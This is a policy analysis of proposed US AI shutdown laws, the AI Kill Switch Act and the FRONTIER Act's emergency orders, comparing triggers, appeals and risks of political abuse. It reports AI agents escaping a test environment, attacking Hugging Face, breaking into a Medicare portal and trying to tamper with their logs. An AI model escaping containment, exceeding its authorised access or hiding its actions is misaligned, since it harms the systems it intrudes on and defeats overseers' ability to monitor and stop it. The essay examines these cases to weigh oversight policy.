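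### Would it have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the attack on Hugging Face and the problems with Anthropic's models in June, but the bill's text makes it doubtful that it answers either.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's systems are no longer in one. That seems the better reading of "red-teaming", but the bill never defines "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the agents' actions fell under that term. It is also unclear whether a shutdown order could cover a model that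 a company uses only internally, even if the company sells other models.

Someone would then have to decide whether the agents had pursued a goal that OpenAI didn't intend. Adam Thierer told Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). By his account, OpenAI intended the goal and was surprised only by the method. The same argument would apply to the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, since OpenAI wanted it to find out what Australia spent on skin medicines. The bill would work better if this trigger covered unauthorised methods as well as unintended goals. The agents' attempts to tamper with their logs fit the trigger about hiding actions more easily, though OpenAI could say that these were also part of the test.

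A shutdown order would have come too late to stop the attack anyway. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and the bill would have given it until 4 August to report. By then an official could only have stopped the same agents from running again, and OpenAI had already halted them.

The June case fits even less well. Researchers had gotten Fable 5 to expose software flaws, but it hadn't resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and nobody had shown that it had caused any damage. There was probably no covered incident, so Homeland Security couldn't have ordered anything, and the Commerce Department would have had to use its export law again.

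In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new containment wording in the FRONTIER Act because of the attack, according to Kelley's (2026) *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Containment is closer to what went wrong in July, when agents escaped a test that was supposed to hold them.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or use inside the company. The section doesn't exclude testing, and the Secretary could act before anything has gone wrong. But the danger would have to be much greater than under the Kill Switch Act.

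The test in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office requires a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving people help with a weapon beyond what they could get from public sources, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

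This section could have applied to OpenAI's unreleased model in July, if the Secretary had been willing to say that the agents' next attack might do a billion dollars of damage. To apply it to Fable 5 in June, the Secretary would have needed evidence that the model offered help with cyberweapons that was not already public. Anthropic's finding that older models could do the same things would have been a strong reply.

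A new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise on such findings. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong critique, casts doubt on whether the bill does enough to set up the office. An official who has days to judge whether a model is about to cause a catastrophe will need people who understand the model, and most of them work for the companies.

The two bills also differ in how a company could fight an order:

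| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the order | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
| How long the order lasts | No limit stated | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; up to 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Appeal to the department | Within 48 hours; the Secretary has 5 days to answer, and silence means no | Within 10 days; a decision follows within 30, and the Secretary must justify the order |
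| Appeal to a court | Within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the penalty for defying a shutdown order is large enough to matter. A company that had earned $500 million, the bill's threshold, would lose that much in 25 days. Failing to keep a working switch would carry a smaller penalty of up to $2 million a day.

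The FRONTIER Act has much better rules for ending a shutdown than the Kill Switch Act. Every order must state what would lead the Secretary to lift it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met. A final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Kill Switch Act has no such conditions, so a company could obey an order, repair its model and still not know what else it had to do.

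The Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court much sooner than the FRONTIER Act, under which a model could be offline for 45 days before any judge could review whether the facts justified the order. Fable 5 was unavailable for only about 18 days. The Secretary can't keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts, but a company could lose many of its customers to competitors in 45 days. Letting a judge suspend a plainly baseless order in the first week would be sensible, and it wouldn't have to delay the order.

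Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule is meant to stop the government from choosing whichever law has the fewest safeguards, but it depends on the government's reason for acting. If the Commerce Department described another order like June's as ordinary protection of American technology, it could argue that section 8 didn't apply. The rule would also block many orders under the Kill Switch Act unless Congress added a reference to section 8 to that bill.

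### Should companies decide alone?

Kennedy would leave the decision to the companies. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that under the bill, anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States has "got to have a kill switch". A company knows its own systems and can stop them fastest. OpenAI says its Control Room takes 35 seconds, which is less time than any government department would need to read a report.

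Speed matters less when a company doesn't want to stop. It may disagree about the danger or fear losing customers, as OpenAI did when it brought back GPT-4o. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called for governments to have tools to intervene. Lieu cited Clark's remark that the industry has an accelerator but no brake pedal, according to a July 2026 report by the news site Arab48. Founders rarely ask for others to have the power to stop their companies, although a rule that applied to every company would also keep Anthropic's rivals from gaining when it slowed down.

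The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much an outside order could help. When managers gave in to their customers one time in ten, the firm withdrew a harmful model only about 77% of the time. If an official ordered a shutdown on half the occasions when the managers gave in, that figure would rise to about 81%, just above the 80% the cautious director needs.

Officials can also shut down harmless models. On her figures, the improvement from 77% to 81% is worth about 0.04, while a wrongful shutdown would lose 0.9 of benefit. She thinks there is a 65% chance the model is harmless, so the government's power would do more harm than good if officials wrongly shut down more than about 7% of harmless models. If the net loss from leaving a harmful model in use were ten times as large, that threshold would rise to about 69%.

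These numbers are invented, but they support reserving the power to order a shutdown for very large harms, as the FRONTIER Act does. For smaller harms, officials would have to be right nearly all the time to do better than a company that usually acts without being ordered to.

### Political abuse

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the Secretary could order a shutdown only in response to a covered incident, and would have to keep the order proportionate to it and report to Congress. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) therefore exaggerates when it warns that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". But the Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred and hears the first appeal. The trigger for loss of control is also very broad. Agents do unintended things all the time, so a Secretary who disliked a company could probably find an incident in any month.

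The Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security both serve the president, and presidents take an interest in particular companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in a scandal. Huang got his job back after 11 days. A president willing to intervene for a chief executive he likes might also use a shutdown order against a company whose chief executive he dislikes.

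Senator Elizabeth Warren drew the opposite lesson from the Nvidia affair, saying Huang's conduct showed why he "cannot be trusted" without regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Both lessons seem right, since the affair is a reason to doubt that companies will police themselves and to limit what a president's appointees can do to them.

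The best reply to the fear of abuse is that the government already has a version of this power under export law and used it in June, when no law set how dangerous a model had to be. It would keep that power even if no shutdown law passed. A shutdown law that required a written finding, a time limit and an early hearing before a judge would protect companies better than they are protected now, provided that it replaced the government's other routes to a shutdown.

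### Disruption and false reassurance

Senator Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Most wouldn't under Lieu and Moran's bill, which covers only very costly systems with very large sales. But the doctors' software might be built on such a system, and would then stop working if Homeland Security shut that system down. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses.

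Lieu and Moran reply that a shutdown would be the last step. A company might first have to slow the system down, disable one of its abilities or move its users to an earlier version. This is a good but incomplete answer, because the bill mentions disruption to critical infrastructure only in its instructions to the department on writing rules. An emergency order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the text doesn't also require the Secretary to weigh what would happen to a hospital that lost the model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act expressly allows an order to cover only particular users or purposes, so the Secretary could stop a model from helping with cyberattacks and leave the hospital connected.

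Thierer's main worry is a "false baseline of safety". He told Reason that companies would do only what the rules required, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Reason compares the bill with the rules for commercial drones, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a drone industry. The comparison is a little unfair, since Lieu and Moran's bill wouldn't require approval before a model's release. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says in Lieu's press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He thinks the bill would speed companies up, because customers will trust an agent with more important work if its maker can stop it.

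There is currently no federal minimum standard. The bill would set one, which could make people complacent, but the greater danger is that a company could meet it with a switch that doesn't work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. No law can change that, but one could at least catch ordinary faults. The bill requires officials to check a company's compliance after an emergency order, but it doesn't expressly require a drill beforehand. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September when the company needed it, and a regular drill might have exposed the fault earlier.

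The press release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. This shows strong support for making companies keep an off-switch, but it doesn't show that voters would want a particular politician to decide when to use it.

### What Congress might do

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Paul refused because he wanted a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence first. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, defended Paul, arguing that Congress should understand AI better before regulating it. The attempt was always unlikely to succeed, since senators had already said that none of the AI bills before them was advancing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in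 *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it hasn't become law when this Congress ends, it will lapse and he would have to reintroduce it. That would be less of a setback than usual, because Democrats won both houses in November and have since elected him to their fourth-highest post in the House.

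The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. They disagree partly about state rules. The original bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, while Trahan would now let them keep stricter ones. Neither the original bill's list of blocked state rules nor the rule that makes section 8 exclusive mentions shutdown orders by a state, so California could apparently still let its own officials order a shutdown.

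Trump is the largest obstacle. He has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and prefers what he calls "self-policing". The accord he signed in September with the heads of six companies relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. His administration's June order shows that he doesn't object to every shutdown, so he may dislike the limits in these bills as much as the powers they grant.

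Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects both parties to be interested in AI legislation but says divided government makes the outcome uncertain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a shutdown bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. Without a new law, an official who wants to stop a dangerous model will have to persuade its maker or find another use for the export rules.
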